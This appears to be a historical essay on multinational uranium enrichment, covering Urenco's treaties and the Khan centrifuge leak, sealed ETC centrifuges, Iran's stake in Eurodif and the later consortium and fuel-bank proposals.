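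Brazil also needed permission to re-export the fuel, and the notes gave the West German government the right to grant it. In a second exchange of notes on 4 September, also printed in Tractatenblad, the Germans promised to get Dutch agreement first. This restored a Dutch veto, but only over uranium sent from the Netherlands. By April 1981 the plan was instead for Capenhurst to enrich the uranium for Brazil, so the veto applied to little or none of the fuel. Brazil's nuclear programme then ran into delays and money problems, and the contract shrank. West Germany never delivered the reprocessing plant, which made the argument over plutonium much less urgent.

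The Dutch government had a veto in March 1976 and did not use it. Afterwards it could only try to regain some influence by delaying a building project, and its partners could get around that by using another plant or leaving the treaty. The Dutch knew this, and the CIA analysts reported that the government wanted to satisfy British and German demands partly to keep some say over their nuclear exports.

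The outcome was only a partial defeat for the Dutch. Brazil accepted limits on plutonium that went beyond the 1976 agreement, which it might not have done if all three suppliers had been as relaxed as Britain and West Germany. It is also unclear what would have happened if the Dutch had voted against the sale at the start. Britain and West Germany would then have had to break the treaty to supply Brazil, a much bigger step than refusing to change a contract.

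### Did the dispute lead to Gronau?

West Germany got its own plant at Gronau, 40 kilometres from Almelo. The Dutch government agreed to it in December 1978, three months after the Brazil notes, and the two may have been a trade. The German threat to build at home if the Dutch delayed also suggests this.

But the idea of a German plant was older than the dispute. Bannink describes secret Joint Committee agreements from 1974 and 1977 that would allow one once Urenco's capacity reached 2,000 tonnes a year. The 1974 agreement came before Brazil had signed anything. The threshold was also less of an obstacle than it might seem, since Urenco promised 2,000 tonnes by 1982 in a 1970s brochure held by the Laka Foundation. According to the CIA, some German businessmen were disappointed when the Dutch approved the expansion, because they had wanted an excuse to push the Netherlands out of Urenco and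 build at Gronau. Uranit applied for its first permit in March 1978 anyway.

In February 1979 Benn announced that the three governments had agreed to the German plant, along with 600 tonnes of capacity at Almelo and 400 at Capenhurst (Hansard, 1979). The Almelo and Capenhurst figures total only half of the 2,000-tonne threshold, so the governments had either dropped it or were counting plans further ahead. They would consult again before construction started, and they were negotiating to extend the partnership until at least 1991. Gronau opened on 15 August 1985, according to a legal opinion by the lawyer Sabine Konrad, when Urenco's total capacity was still only about 1,500 tonnes. The Brazil dispute probably brought the plant forward and strengthened the German case for it, but West Germany would very likely have built one anyway.

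Dutch members of parliament had supported expanding Almelo on the assumption that this would make a German plant unnecessary. If Bannink is right about the earlier agreements, their government already knew this assumption was false. The evidence for those agreements is indirect because the committee's papers are closed. When the Laka Foundation tried to obtain some of them, an Amsterdam court ruled that the treaty's secrecy rules take precedence over national law. Under such rules, a parliament can debate how its government should vote without being able to find out what the government has already conceded.

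### The merger of 1993

In August 1993 the partners combined their businesses under Urenco Limited, a holding company that owned the Dutch, British and German plants and absorbed Centec. UCN, BNFL and Uranit each held a third of the group, so the Netherlands now owned the same share of Almelo as of Capenhurst and Gronau. UCN's accounts later showed one-third of the group's results, regardless of how much the Almelo plant earned. A shareholder in that position has little financial reason to favour the plant in its own country, although a government may still care about the jobs there.

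The merger did not change the Joint Committee's voting rules or reduce a host country's legal power over its site. In a licensing dispute that began in the late 1980s, the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, annulled several permits for Almelo, and the government kept the plant running on temporary ones. The next extension opened in March 2000, after long delays. Capenhurst stayed partly separate for longer because BNFL shared the site and also worked there for the British military. Urenco has been the only licence holder there since 2012.

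## 1975–2011: Urenco's centrifuge secrets, the Khan leak and sealed machines

The partners in Urenco could build machines together only if they shared their designs. Under the Treaty of Almelo, each government gave the joint companies a free licence to use its existing centrifuge inventions, and the companies owned whatever came out of joint research. Article IV allowed a government to use its partners' information or pass it on only for the joint work, unless the partners agreed otherwise.

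### How the partners classified their secrets

Annex II of the treaty, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), sets out the secrecy rules. The three governments followed a common classification policy and matched their grades, so a British SECRET document became GEHEIM in West Germany and the Netherlands. Each government had to protect its partners' documents as carefully as its own, and at least to a minimum standard that all three had agreed. It could not downgrade a document without the consent of the country it came from. To visit a restricted hall in another country, an engineer needed clearance at home, and his own security agency had to send a letter ahead stating how long he could stay and the highest grade of secret he could see.

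The security standards were common to all the countries, but each government named an agency to enforce them on its own territory. The Joint Committee could ask these agencies for reports, but it had no inspectors. If a secret leaked, the agency had to tell the committee or the country the secret came from without delay. Only the country where the leak happened could investigate and prosecute, although the others could hand over evidence and had a right to be told the outcome.

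The annex does not mention subcontractors or employees from outside the three countries. The agreed minimum standards may have covered them, but the governments did not publish those.

### What Khan could see

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, joined FDO in May 1972. FDO was an Amsterdam laboratory in the Stork engineering group that worked on centrifuges for UCN, the Dutch partner in Urenco. Khan's low-level clearance did not cover visits to the Almelo plant, but he went there with his employer's consent within days of starting work and repeatedly afterwards.

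The partners had rejected the Dutch centrifuge in 1973, so the Almelo plant needed the German designs in Dutch. In late 1974 Khan spent 16 days there helping to translate them. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had already written to Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, to offer his help with a bomb.

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO and a colleague of Khan's, told Dutch officials in September 1976 that Khan had asked him the previous year to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. He also reported several offers of a free ticket to Pakistan. FDO had already moved Khan away from centrifuge work in October 1975, and in December he had left for Pakistan, where he soon ran the country's enrichment programme. He knew the centrifuge designs and which European firms could make the parts.

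### What the Dutch inquiry found

A West German television report made the affair public in March 1979, and the Dutch government asked officials from several ministries to investigate. They finished their report that October. Parliament discussed an adapted version in 1980, but the ministries did not release the original until 22 December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*. In its covering letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government called the release a special step. Officials still blacked out any names of people and companies that were not already public.

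The version for parliament left out the most serious finding, that Khan had obtained parts of the technology for the 4M, a very advanced centrifuge. Officials had concluded this by July 1979, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. The version for parliament also said very little about what else he might have taken.

Several controls had failed by then. Khan's employer ignored the limit that his clearance placed on him. His translation assignments gave him far more information than his own job required. Veerman's warning came too late to stop Khan, and it harmed Veerman more than Khan. Veerman lost his job and the government intimidated him, according to the Dutch Socialist Party's statement *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016).

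Khan also kept his links with Dutch industry after he left his job. *WOB*, an index kept by the Dutch anti-arms-trade group Stop Wapenhandel, lists the attachments to the inquiry report. They include a letter in which FDO recommended Khan, his later letters to former colleagues, and a summary of FDO's deals with Pakistan. According to *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, the government also told parliament that a Dutch supplier had exported 6,500 specially hard tubes. Secrecy rules for documents did little to stop Khan's purchases because he already knew what to order.

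The prosecution also failed. The authorities announced a criminal inquiry in February 1981 but did not issue an arrest warrant for Khan, because Pakistan would not have extradited him. They also opened preliminary investigations of FDO and of Van Doorne's Transmissie, a firm in Tilburg. An Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not properly received the summons. His criminal file later went missing from the Amsterdam courts.

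The security services may have noticed Khan and chosen to leave him alone. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. The Dutch Socialist Party (SP) wants the body that audits the country's intelligence services to investigate this. If Lubbers was right, better vetting would not have been enough, because the host government had a reason not to act and the treaty gave nobody else the power to intervene.

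### From Pakistan to Iran and Libya

Pakistan's first production centrifuge, the P-1, was based on a Dutch design, and its successor, the P-2, on a German one. From 1987, Khan's suppliers and middlemen sold designs and parts to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, is a copy of the P-1. The Libyan sale ended in October 2003, when Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Libya then gave up its weapons programme and handed over evidence that exposed the network.

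Like Khan, agents of Iraq stole Urenco technology (Hibbs and Rengifo 2013, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*). In the late 1980s, former employees of MAN Technologie, a German contractor to Urenco, sold Iraq drawings of machines more modern than the ones Khan had seen.

### Would a national programme have leaked too?

Hansard records a December 1979 debate in which one British member of parliament claimed that the Khan leak had done more damage than Klaus Fuchs and Alan Nunn May, physicists who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Another replied that Khan had never worked for Urenco, and that nobody should blame a successful three-nation venture.

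The second speaker was right about who employed Khan. FDO was a Dutch contractor under Dutch vetting and would probably have hired him for a purely Dutch programme as well. The sales to Iraq also came from a national contractor, and the Soviet programme lost its centrifuge design when it let Gernot Zippe go home to Austria.

But a purely Dutch programme would not have had German drawings at Almelo or needed anyone to translate them. Because the partners had pooled their work, weak Dutch vetting exposed the designs of two countries. West Germany could not vet the staff of an Amsterdam laboratory or prosecute the man who took its centrifuge design. So shared custody probably did not cause the leak, but it made the leak larger and left West Germany with no remedy. States that pool anything easy to copy, including model weights, take on the same risk, because every member then depends on the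 least careful one.

### ETC and the Treaty of Cardiff

The later answer was to supply centrifuges sealed, as "black boxes", and France was the first large test of this approach. France needed to replace its old diffusion plant, and Areva, the state-controlled nuclear company whose fuel business is now called Orano, wanted Urenco's centrifuges. Urenco had put its centrifuge research and manufacturing into a separate business, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and Areva bought half of ETC in 2006.

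ETC designs and makes the centrifuges, installs them in the customer's hall and connects them. The operator only feeds in the gas, controls the flows and collects the product. In a few "gray" areas, as Hibbs and Rengifo call them, ETC has given limited classified information to regulators who need to know that a plant is safe and to workers who assemble centrifuges for ETC.

Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and France set the terms in the Treaty of Cardiff, signed on 12 July 2005 and printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). A Quadripartite Committee of the four governments supervises ETC and decides unanimously, like Urenco's Joint Committee. It must approve any transfer of the technology outside the four countries, any change in who controls ETC, and the sites of ETC's factories.

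The most important change is in Article VII(2), which says that owning shares in ETC, directly or indirectly, gives nobody access to classified information. Areva could therefore own half of ETC, which makes the centrifuges, without seeing the drawings. Urenco and Areva also still competed in selling enrichment, and the European Commission insisted, on antitrust grounds, that they keep their commercial data from ETC's managers.

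Annex II of the Cardiff treaty has two rules that the Almelo annex lacks. Access to material graded confidential or above requires a "need to know" as well as a clearance, and citizens of other countries cannot see it unless the committee agrees. Either rule would have kept the German documents from Khan if FDO had obeyed it, but FDO had ignored the limits that already applied to him.

France accepted other limits in return for the machines. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it could have kept its enrichment plants outside IAEA safeguards, but Article V permanently places every French plant with ETC centrifuges under those safeguards. The French government must also ensure that these plants do not make weapon-grade uranium for weapons. The Almelo rule that new commercial research must be offered first to the joint companies also carried over. That research must now be offered first to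 ETC, and the rule binds Urenco and Areva as well as the governments.

The Treaty of Cardiff is harder to leave than the Treaty of Almelo. It runs for 30 years from July 2006, and a government can withdraw only when that term or a later ten-year extension ends, so none can use the threat of leaving to force a decision until the 2030s. The Dutch parliament still debated the treaty at length before ratifying it, which Hibbs and Rengifo link to the memory of Khan.

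### American plants under the Washington and Paris treaties

The United States had its own centrifuge programme but no commercial plant, and Urenco wanted to build one there with American partners. In a 1990 interim agreement, the three Almelo governments let Urenco give the joint venture only the classified information it needed to get a licence and prepare for construction (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990). A full agreement followed in Washington in July 1992, and its Dutch text appears in Tractatenblad as *vestiging, bouw en exploitatie van een installatie voor de verrijking van uranium* (1992). The plant opened at Eunice, New Mexico, in 2010, and Urenco now owns it.

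The Washington agreement limits the technology, the plant and the uranium it produces to peaceful, non-explosive use. The American government may send the technology only to the other parties to the agreement. It may not use the information for any other purpose, commercial or otherwise, without the three governments' written consent. These duties continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the equipment remains in the United States and is usable.

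American law also limited what information could go to Europe. It treats information about enrichment, including measurements from a plant full of European centrifuges, as "Restricted Data", which the government could not simply send abroad. Urenco might have lost the right to see how its own machines were performing.

To solve this, the agreement has Urenco write a guide to the readings and faults it expects, based on its experience in Europe, and the American government reviews and accepts it. Before data leaves the plant, a classification officer approved by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks it against the guide. Data that matches the guide can go to Urenco. The officer holds back anything that looks new, and the governments discuss it. The commission also audits a sample of the transfers. The host therefore decides which results the supplier can see, even though the supplier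 controls the design.

The Treaty of Paris, signed in February 2011, extended this system to further American plants that Urenco or Areva might build with ETC machines. The text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012) also limits what the two competitors can learn from plant data. French citizens at ETC cannot see data that is new to Areva, and British, German and Dutch citizens there cannot see data that is new to Urenco. Areva planned a plant in Idaho but never built it.

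France and the United States therefore got their plants on different terms. France has a vote on the committee that supervises ETC, and Areva owned half the company. The United States has no vote or ownership share, only a right to be consulted, but it licenses the Eunice plant and controls the land it stands on.

### Who has power over a sealed plant

An operator that cannot build or repair its centrifuges depends on the company that can. This has little immediate effect, because modern centrifuges run for decades with almost no maintenance and operators usually leave failed machines in place. It matters more when a plant has to expand or replace worn-out machines, because ETC is the only source of compatible ones.

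The Cardiff negotiators tried to limit this power. Article II(6) protects the right of Urenco and Areva to as many centrifuges as they certify they need, and Article II(7) stops ETC from favouring some customers or plants over others. But the rule against favouritism covers only plants in the four countries, so it does not protect Eunice. The American government has no direct right to machines. It relies on Urenco's right and on a promise by the four governments not to use the Cardiff treaty to obstruct the Washington agreement.

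The peaceful-use terms at Eunice have already constrained the US weapons programme, which needs enriched uranium for the reactors that make tritium, a hydrogen isotope used in its warheads. Because it cannot buy that fuel from Eunice, the government has kept paying to develop an American centrifuge. Britain later ran into the limits on ETC's technology too, when it sought enrichment for military purposes. A country without its own centrifuge design would have nothing similar to fall back on. Russia offered its foreign partners at Angarsk the same kind of sealed access.

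The supplier's power is also limited because the machines are in someone else's building. The four governments recognised this in the Treaty of Cardiff, which defines classified information to include anything that could be learned from the equipment itself. Clearances and sealed casings can keep out shareholders, visitors and a dishonest employee. They could not stop a host government from seizing the plant and taking a centrifuge apart, although copying the machine would still take it years.

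## 1973–2026: Eurodif, French control and Iran's stake

France was the only Eurodif partner with an enrichment design, so the partners had no shared design to protect. French engineers already enriched uranium for bombs by gaseous diffusion at Pierrelatte, in the Rhône valley. In the early 1970s France invited other countries to help pay for a much larger civilian plant using the same method. The partners would buy shares in a company, and each could take enriched uranium in proportion to its shares. France would build and run the plant and keep the technology to itself.

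The Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains the appeal of this design. Partners who never work in the plant have little chance to steal its technology or uranium, and a host that already has nuclear weapons has no need to secretly divert fuel to make them. Part-ownership should also give the partners a reliable supply. But partners who do not understand the machines cannot easily judge whether to pay for new ones. French law alone governed the plant, whereas Urenco had a treaty and a committee of governments, each with a veto.

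### From study group to French company

President Georges Pompidou proposed a joint European study at the end of 1969. Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant*, which draws on a 1974 study by Simone Courteix, lists six countries in the group that formed in February 1972: France, Belgium, Italy, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. The last three, which were already partners in Urenco, left. Spain and Sweden joined, and in 1973 they founded Eurodif with France, Belgium and Italy.

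In November 1973 the French government approved a plant with a capacity of 9 million SWU a year, about 20 times Urenco's capacity in 1980. Italy had offered a site at Tarquinia, but the French site at Tricastin, next to Pierrelatte, won in February 1974. The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the French atomic energy agency, took charge of construction. The estimated cost was 7.4 billion francs for the plant, plus about 5 billion for four reactors that the French state electricity company would build to power it. France would therefore supply the machines, the operators and the electricity.

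Sweden left Eurodif in 1974, and its 10% stake went to Iran. The Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, wanted a large nuclear industry, and the jump in oil prices had given him the money for it. In June 1974 France and Iran agreed on a package that included five power reactors, enriched fuel, a research centre and training for Iranian scientists. It also promised Iran "access to the uranium enrichment industry", which could mean anything from a board seat to the technology itself.

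The French Court of Cassation's judgment in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989) describes Iran's contracts. On 23 February 1975 Iran undertook to lend the French atomic energy commission (CEA) $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment. (Most accounts call this the 1974 loan, after the framework agreement.) Iran would also control 10% of Eurodif's capital and could buy 10% of its enriched uranium. At full capacity, that share would have fuelled about seven large reactors. Iran held its stake through a new company, Sofidif, in which the CEA had 60% and Iran's atomic energy organisation 40%.

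### Who could win a vote

France held 28% of Eurodif directly, Italy 25%, Belgium and Spain 11% each, and Sofidif 25%. These figures come from a 1977 report by S. A. Levin and S. Blumkin, of the American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, quoted in Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. The report carries a disclaimer about the accuracy of its information, but the French court and foreign ministry later gave matching figures for Iran's share.

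France's 60% share of Sofidif gave it an economic interest of 15% in Eurodif, and Iran's share gave it 10%. But Sofidif cast its 25% vote as a single block, so France directed all of it if Sofidif voted as its majority owner wished.

| Country | Held directly | Held through Sofidif | Economic interest | Votes it could direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 28% | 15% | 43% | 53% |
| Italy | 25% | none | 25% | 25% |
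| Belgium | 11% | none | 11% | 11% |
| Spain | 11% | none | 11% | 11% |
| Iran | none | 10% | 10% | none |

France had 43% of the economic interest, and with only that share of the votes it could have lost if all its partners had opposed it. Sofidif gave it another ten percentage points, bringing its share of the votes to 53%. Italy, Belgium and Spain together had the other 47%, so they could not outvote France on ordinary business even if they all agreed.

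The journalist Dominique Lorentz claimed in 2002, and Wikipedia repeats, that Sofidif's 25% of Eurodif gave Iran a blocking minority. Under the general French law on companies of this type, changing the statutes takes two-thirds of the votes cast, so blocking a change takes more than a third. Sofidif's stake was too small unless Eurodif's own rules required a larger majority. Even then, the block would have belonged to Sofidif, where France had the majority. Iran's 40% of Sofidif was probably enough to stop France from rewriting Sofidif's statutes, but not to let Iran decide how Sofidif voted, although an unpublished agreement between the two owners could have given it some say. Italy was the shareholder best placed to block changes in Eurodif, because it needed only Belgium or Spain to pass one-third.

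In 1975 the partners set up a second company, Coredif, to study demand and perhaps build another diffusion plant. Eurodif held 51% of it, France 29% and Iran 20%. Including its 10% stake in Eurodif, Iran had about a quarter of the economic interest in Coredif, and France had about half. But France controlled 80% of the votes, because it could direct Eurodif's as well as its own. Iran was therefore putting in a much larger share of the money than in Eurodif without getting any closer to control. The partners never built the second plant.

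### The cancellation of 1979

In 1977 Iran paid Eurodif another $180 million for future enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association. Around the time of the 1979 revolution, Iran stopped paying both its bills as a customer and the advances it owed as a shareholder, and stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed, according to the Court of Cassation's judgment. Several months later, in June 1979, the new government announced that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would buy no more enriched uranium. The plant began operating that year.

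Iran wanted its $1 billion back with interest. Eurodif and Sofidif wanted compensation, because they had planned capacity around a customer that had left. They began arbitration, as the contracts provided, and asked a Paris commercial court to freeze the money that the CEA and the French state owed Iran. The court froze a provisional 9 billion francs.

The French courts then disagreed for most of a decade over whether they could freeze the debt. Foreign courts normally cannot seize a state's property, except when the state has committed it to a commercial activity and the claim arises from that activity. In April 1982 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled for Iran. It accepted that the loan had paid for a commercial plant, but reasoned that the money would become ordinary public funds once Iran got it back. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned this ruling in March 1984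 because the debt came from the same funds that Iran had committed to the nuclear programme. An appeal court at Versailles restored the freeze in July 1986, and the Court of Cassation dismissed Iran's last appeals in March 1989. It held that judges could infer the loan's purpose from the other agreements, even though the loan contract did not state it.

Framatome, the French reactor builder, also sought the same money. Iran's new government had also dropped a contract with Framatome for two reactors, and the company applied for a freeze after an arbitration award in July 1985, according to the Court of Cassation's *Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs (Iran) v Société Framatome* (1990).

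The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the loan and the fuel orders were one bargain. If they were separate, France had borrowed $1 billion under a state guarantee and had to repay it, whatever Iran did about its orders. If they were linked, Iran had broken its side of the bargain, and the French companies could reasonably keep the money until an arbitrator had settled their losses. The French case is stronger than Iranian accounts suggest, because Iran defaulted months before it cancelled, and a shareholder that leaves a plant costing billions of francs shifts its share of the costs to the others.

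Iran also had good reason to feel trapped. It had lent money to build the plant and received no fuel, and the courts deciding whether it would be repaid were French, like the borrower. The 1982 ruling suggests that the judges were not merely serving the government, but Iran could not put similar pressure on France, which held the plant, the uranium and the money.

### The hostage crisis and the killing of Georges Besse

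During the dispute, groups linked to Iran held French journalists and diplomats hostage in Lebanon, and bombs went off in Paris in 1986. On 17 November 1986, gunmen killed Georges Besse, Eurodif's first chairman, who by then ran the carmaker Renault. According to Wikipedia, a partial agreement reached the same day committed France to repaying $330 million.

Lorentz argued that Iran was behind the violence and used it to get its money. She considered the hostage-taking and the Eurodif dispute inseparable, and believed Besse died because he opposed a deal. She relied partly on claims attributed to French counter-terrorism services. Action Directe, a French far-left group, claimed the killing, and sceptics doubt that Marxist-Leninists would have worked for an Islamic government. France was also arming Iraq in its war against Iran, which gave Tehran a separate and larger grievance. The coincidence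 of dates is weak evidence too, because the trade newsletter MEES had covered the agreement by 3 November, two weeks before the murder. Iran may well have used the hostages as leverage in several disputes, including this one, but the claim that it ordered Besse's killing remains unproven.

France paid the $330 million on 22 November. MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987) reported that the agreement also sent the rest of the loan dispute to international arbitration, which the Iranian parliament ratified on 17 May 1987. In December 1986, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation visited the Eurodif plant and proposed working together again, but the two countries signed nothing.

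### The 1991 settlement

France and Iran settled at the end of 1991 on terms that are still partly secret. Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, according to the Arms Control Association. American consumer prices had reached about two and a half times their 1975 level, so if Iran received nothing more, it recovered roughly two-thirds of the loan's original value after inflation. The French companies also received compensation, partly from an export insurer.

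By then Iran wanted the fuel as well. Wikipedia dates its first demand for 10% of the output to 1981, while the Arms Control Association describes a change of position shortly before the settlement. France replied that the supply contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver. Iran was already under Western sanctions and had no working power reactor to put the fuel in. In Iran's view, France was refusing a shareholder a product that its shares had once entitled it to buy.

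The settlement left Iran with its 40% of Sofidif. A spokesperson for the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif only sat on Eurodif's supervisory board and passed on dividends. Wikipedia's article says in one place that Iran kept its right to 10% of the uranium, but elsewhere reports the ministry's denial. The ministry had an interest in playing down Iran's stake, but its account fits the fact that Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran.

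The Sunday Herald's *Iran has shares in French nuclear facility* reported that Iran was choosing new representatives for Sofidif's board in 2006 and claimed that Iran had been learning about enrichment through the partnership. Board members may have seen commercial plans, but these would have taught them little about how to build a plant. Eurodif also still used diffusion, while Iran was enriching with centrifuges from Khan's network.

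Iran also lost its dividends after the UN Security Council froze the assets of the country's atomic energy organisation in December 2006 because of its enrichment work. A French decree of February 2007 required the economy minister to approve any payment to the organisation, and the government blocked Sofidif's dividend. Iran still owned part of the plant but could not take its uranium, see its technology or collect its profits.

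### How the other partners fared

Belgium and Spain had no comparable public dispute with France. The plant ran for 33 years, supplied about 100 reactors worldwide and in 2007 produced a quarter of the world's enriched uranium. Partners that paid their share and kept good relations with France could therefore get what they had been promised. Italy had less use for its share after its voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and it had shut its last reactors by 1990.

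France still made the most important decisions. Areva, which by then ran Eurodif, replaced the plant with one that used ETC centrifuges. Belgium, Italy and Spain were not parties to the Treaty of Cardiff, so they had no vote on the technology that replaced theirs. Areva and the French electricity company decided the closing date, and the French prime minister urged them to agree quickly. Demand fell after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, and Eurodif stopped enriching uranium on 7 June 2012. As host, France also has to handle the cleanup, including about 300,000 tonnes of waste and thirty years of dismantling.

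### Eurodif as an argument against foreign enrichment

Iranian officials cite France's refusal to supply fuel as proof that they cannot rely on foreign enrichment and therefore need their own. They leave out that Iran cancelled the orders first. Their argument is more persuasive for the later period, because by 1991 Iran had settled its debts with France and still could not buy the fuel. The French government may have been right to refuse a country it suspected of wanting a bomb. But a state under suspicion is the kind of customer that would be asked to depend on a plant abroad, so the refusal showed Iran that the supply was likely to fail when relations were bad.

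In 2005, Russia offered Iran part-ownership of an enrichment plant on Russian soil. The Arms Control Association suggested that memories of Eurodif might explain Iran's reluctance. The offer fell through, but *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!* (Loukianova, 2008) traces Russia's enrichment centre at Angarsk to that offer. In 2008, Roland Dumas, who had negotiated for France as foreign minister, suggested that Iran's remaining stake in Eurodif could help Western governments control Iran's nuclear programme.

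### Proposals for a regional consortium in 2025

Iran and the United States both proposed a regional enrichment consortium in May 2025, but their proposals differed. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, presented a plan at talks in Oman on 11 May, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would be members, and the United States might take part. The Iranian newspaper *Khorasan* first reported the plan, and neither Iran nor the United States published any details. The Arms Control Association reported that American officials denied having discussed the plan.

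Enrichment would have continued in Iran, with Saudi Arabia and the UAE as co-owners. The Express Tribune's *Iran proposes partnership with UAE, KSA to enrich uranium* (2025), citing the Guardian, reported that Iran would give them access to its technology and regarded this as a concession. France had offered its partners no such access. The drawback for Washington was that the plan would have spread enrichment knowledge to two more countries while leaving the centrifuges under Iranian government control.

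The American version followed on 31 May, when the White House envoy Steve Witkoff sent Iran a written offer. According to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025), Oman suggested the consortium in the offer and the United States adopted the idea. The IAEA and the United States would monitor the plant, which Washington wanted outside Iran. Fassihi, Sanger and Swan reported in *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (2025) that Iran could keep enriching to low levels at first, but would have to stop once it began receiving benefits such as new reactors or fuel from the consortium.

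This would have made Iran part-owner of a plant in another country, as it had been in Eurodif. A senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium could be the basis of a deal if it was inside Iran (*Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). On 4 June the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American offer and said that ending enrichment in Iran was "out of the question" (Sinaiee, *Island vibes?*, 2025).

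Omani and Saudi officials suggested a compromise site on an island in the Gulf, according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabian and Omani officials propose nuclear facilities for Iran* (2025). Iran might have pushed for one of its own islands, which would have left unresolved which country would host the plant. Later that month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The strikes stopped enrichment but left some of the material and equipment that a weapons programme would need.

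### What remained of the idea in 2026

The consortium came up again when talks resumed in February 2026, but the reports conflict. According to *Iran Mulls Shipping Enriched Uranium to Russia*, from the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, the Wall Street Journal reported that Iranian officials had floated a regional group to make fuel plates for use in Iran. Making plates from already enriched uranium is a later and much less sensitive step than enrichment. According to VietNamNet's *Đề xuất bất ngờ của Iran về làm giàu uranium*, the Guardian reported discussion of tying Iran's own enrichment to an international consortium, but the Guardian's Iranian sources denied that anyone had raised this.

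Iran made its last prewar offer on 26 February, two days before the United States and Israel attacked. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, relying on officials who knew the offer's contents, describes a pause of several years followed by enrichment to fuel research reactors.

In April Ali Nikzad, the deputy speaker of Iran's parliament, gave another version. He said that the United States and Saudi Arabia were to join a consortium inside Iran that would dilute 450 kg of enriched uranium, but that Washington then backed out (Iran International, *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says*, 2026). Even if he was right, the consortium would only have diluted an existing stockpile, not run an enrichment plant.

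The stockpile has dominated the talks since. In June the two governments signed a memorandum in Islamabad that was meant to halt the war and allow 60 days for nuclear negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). Around the UN meetings in September, Iran offered to dilute its 60%-enriched uranium and send it to a third party, sources told The National. By 20 November Araghchi had made keeping the uranium in Iran a red line, according to an interview summarised in The Times of Israel's *Iran's FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026).

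Mediators were also reportedly working on a plan that would let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67% at home. *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, attributes the plan to Qatar and Pakistan and quotes Iran's foreign ministry denying any recent nuclear talks. On 21 November, webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that Iran and the US were deadlocked over the stockpile.

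## 2003–2010: the debate over fuel banks and the right to enrich

Other countries could share Iran's doubts about foreign suppliers, and between 2003 and 2010 the IAEA and the countries that sell enrichment tried to remove those doubts by guaranteeing fuel supplies. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, started the debate in October 2003 with a more radical proposal in The Economist. He wrote that only plants under multinational control should enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, and that countries with a legitimate need should be assured of a supply in return.

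That same month Western governments stopped the ship carrying Khan's centrifuge parts to Libya. Iran was under pressure to explain enrichment work it had hidden from inspectors since the 1980s. North Korea had announced in January that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires only three months' notice, so a country could in theory build an enrichment plant lawfully and then leave. Many governments also expected a boom in nuclear power. Yudin (2009), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, cites an estimate that world capacity could double by 2030. Capacity has grown far more slowly, but at the time it seemed likely that many more countries would want their own fuel plants.

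In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have working plants. Many governments thought this would break the NPT. ElBaradei wanted an alternative, and in June 2004 he asked a group of experts, chaired by the former IAEA safeguards chief Bruno Pellaud, to study it.

### The options in the 2005 report

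The group's report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), is often cited by its document number, INFCIRC/640. It compares five enrichment arrangements with a nationally owned plant under ordinary safeguards.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment companies promise to replace a supplier that cuts off a customer | Easy to set up, and spreads no technology | Customers may not trust the promise, and exports still need government consent |
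| A group of governments guarantees supply | Governments can pay for the reserve | The same few countries remain in control |
| The IAEA guarantees supply, perhaps from uranium it owns | Wider membership makes the promise more reassuring | The 35 countries on its Board would have to approve |
| Owners convert a national plant to multinational ownership | Nobody has to build anything | Customers would want several such plants in politically different countries |
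| Several countries build a new joint plant | Partners watch each other | Technology may leak, and the plant may not pay |

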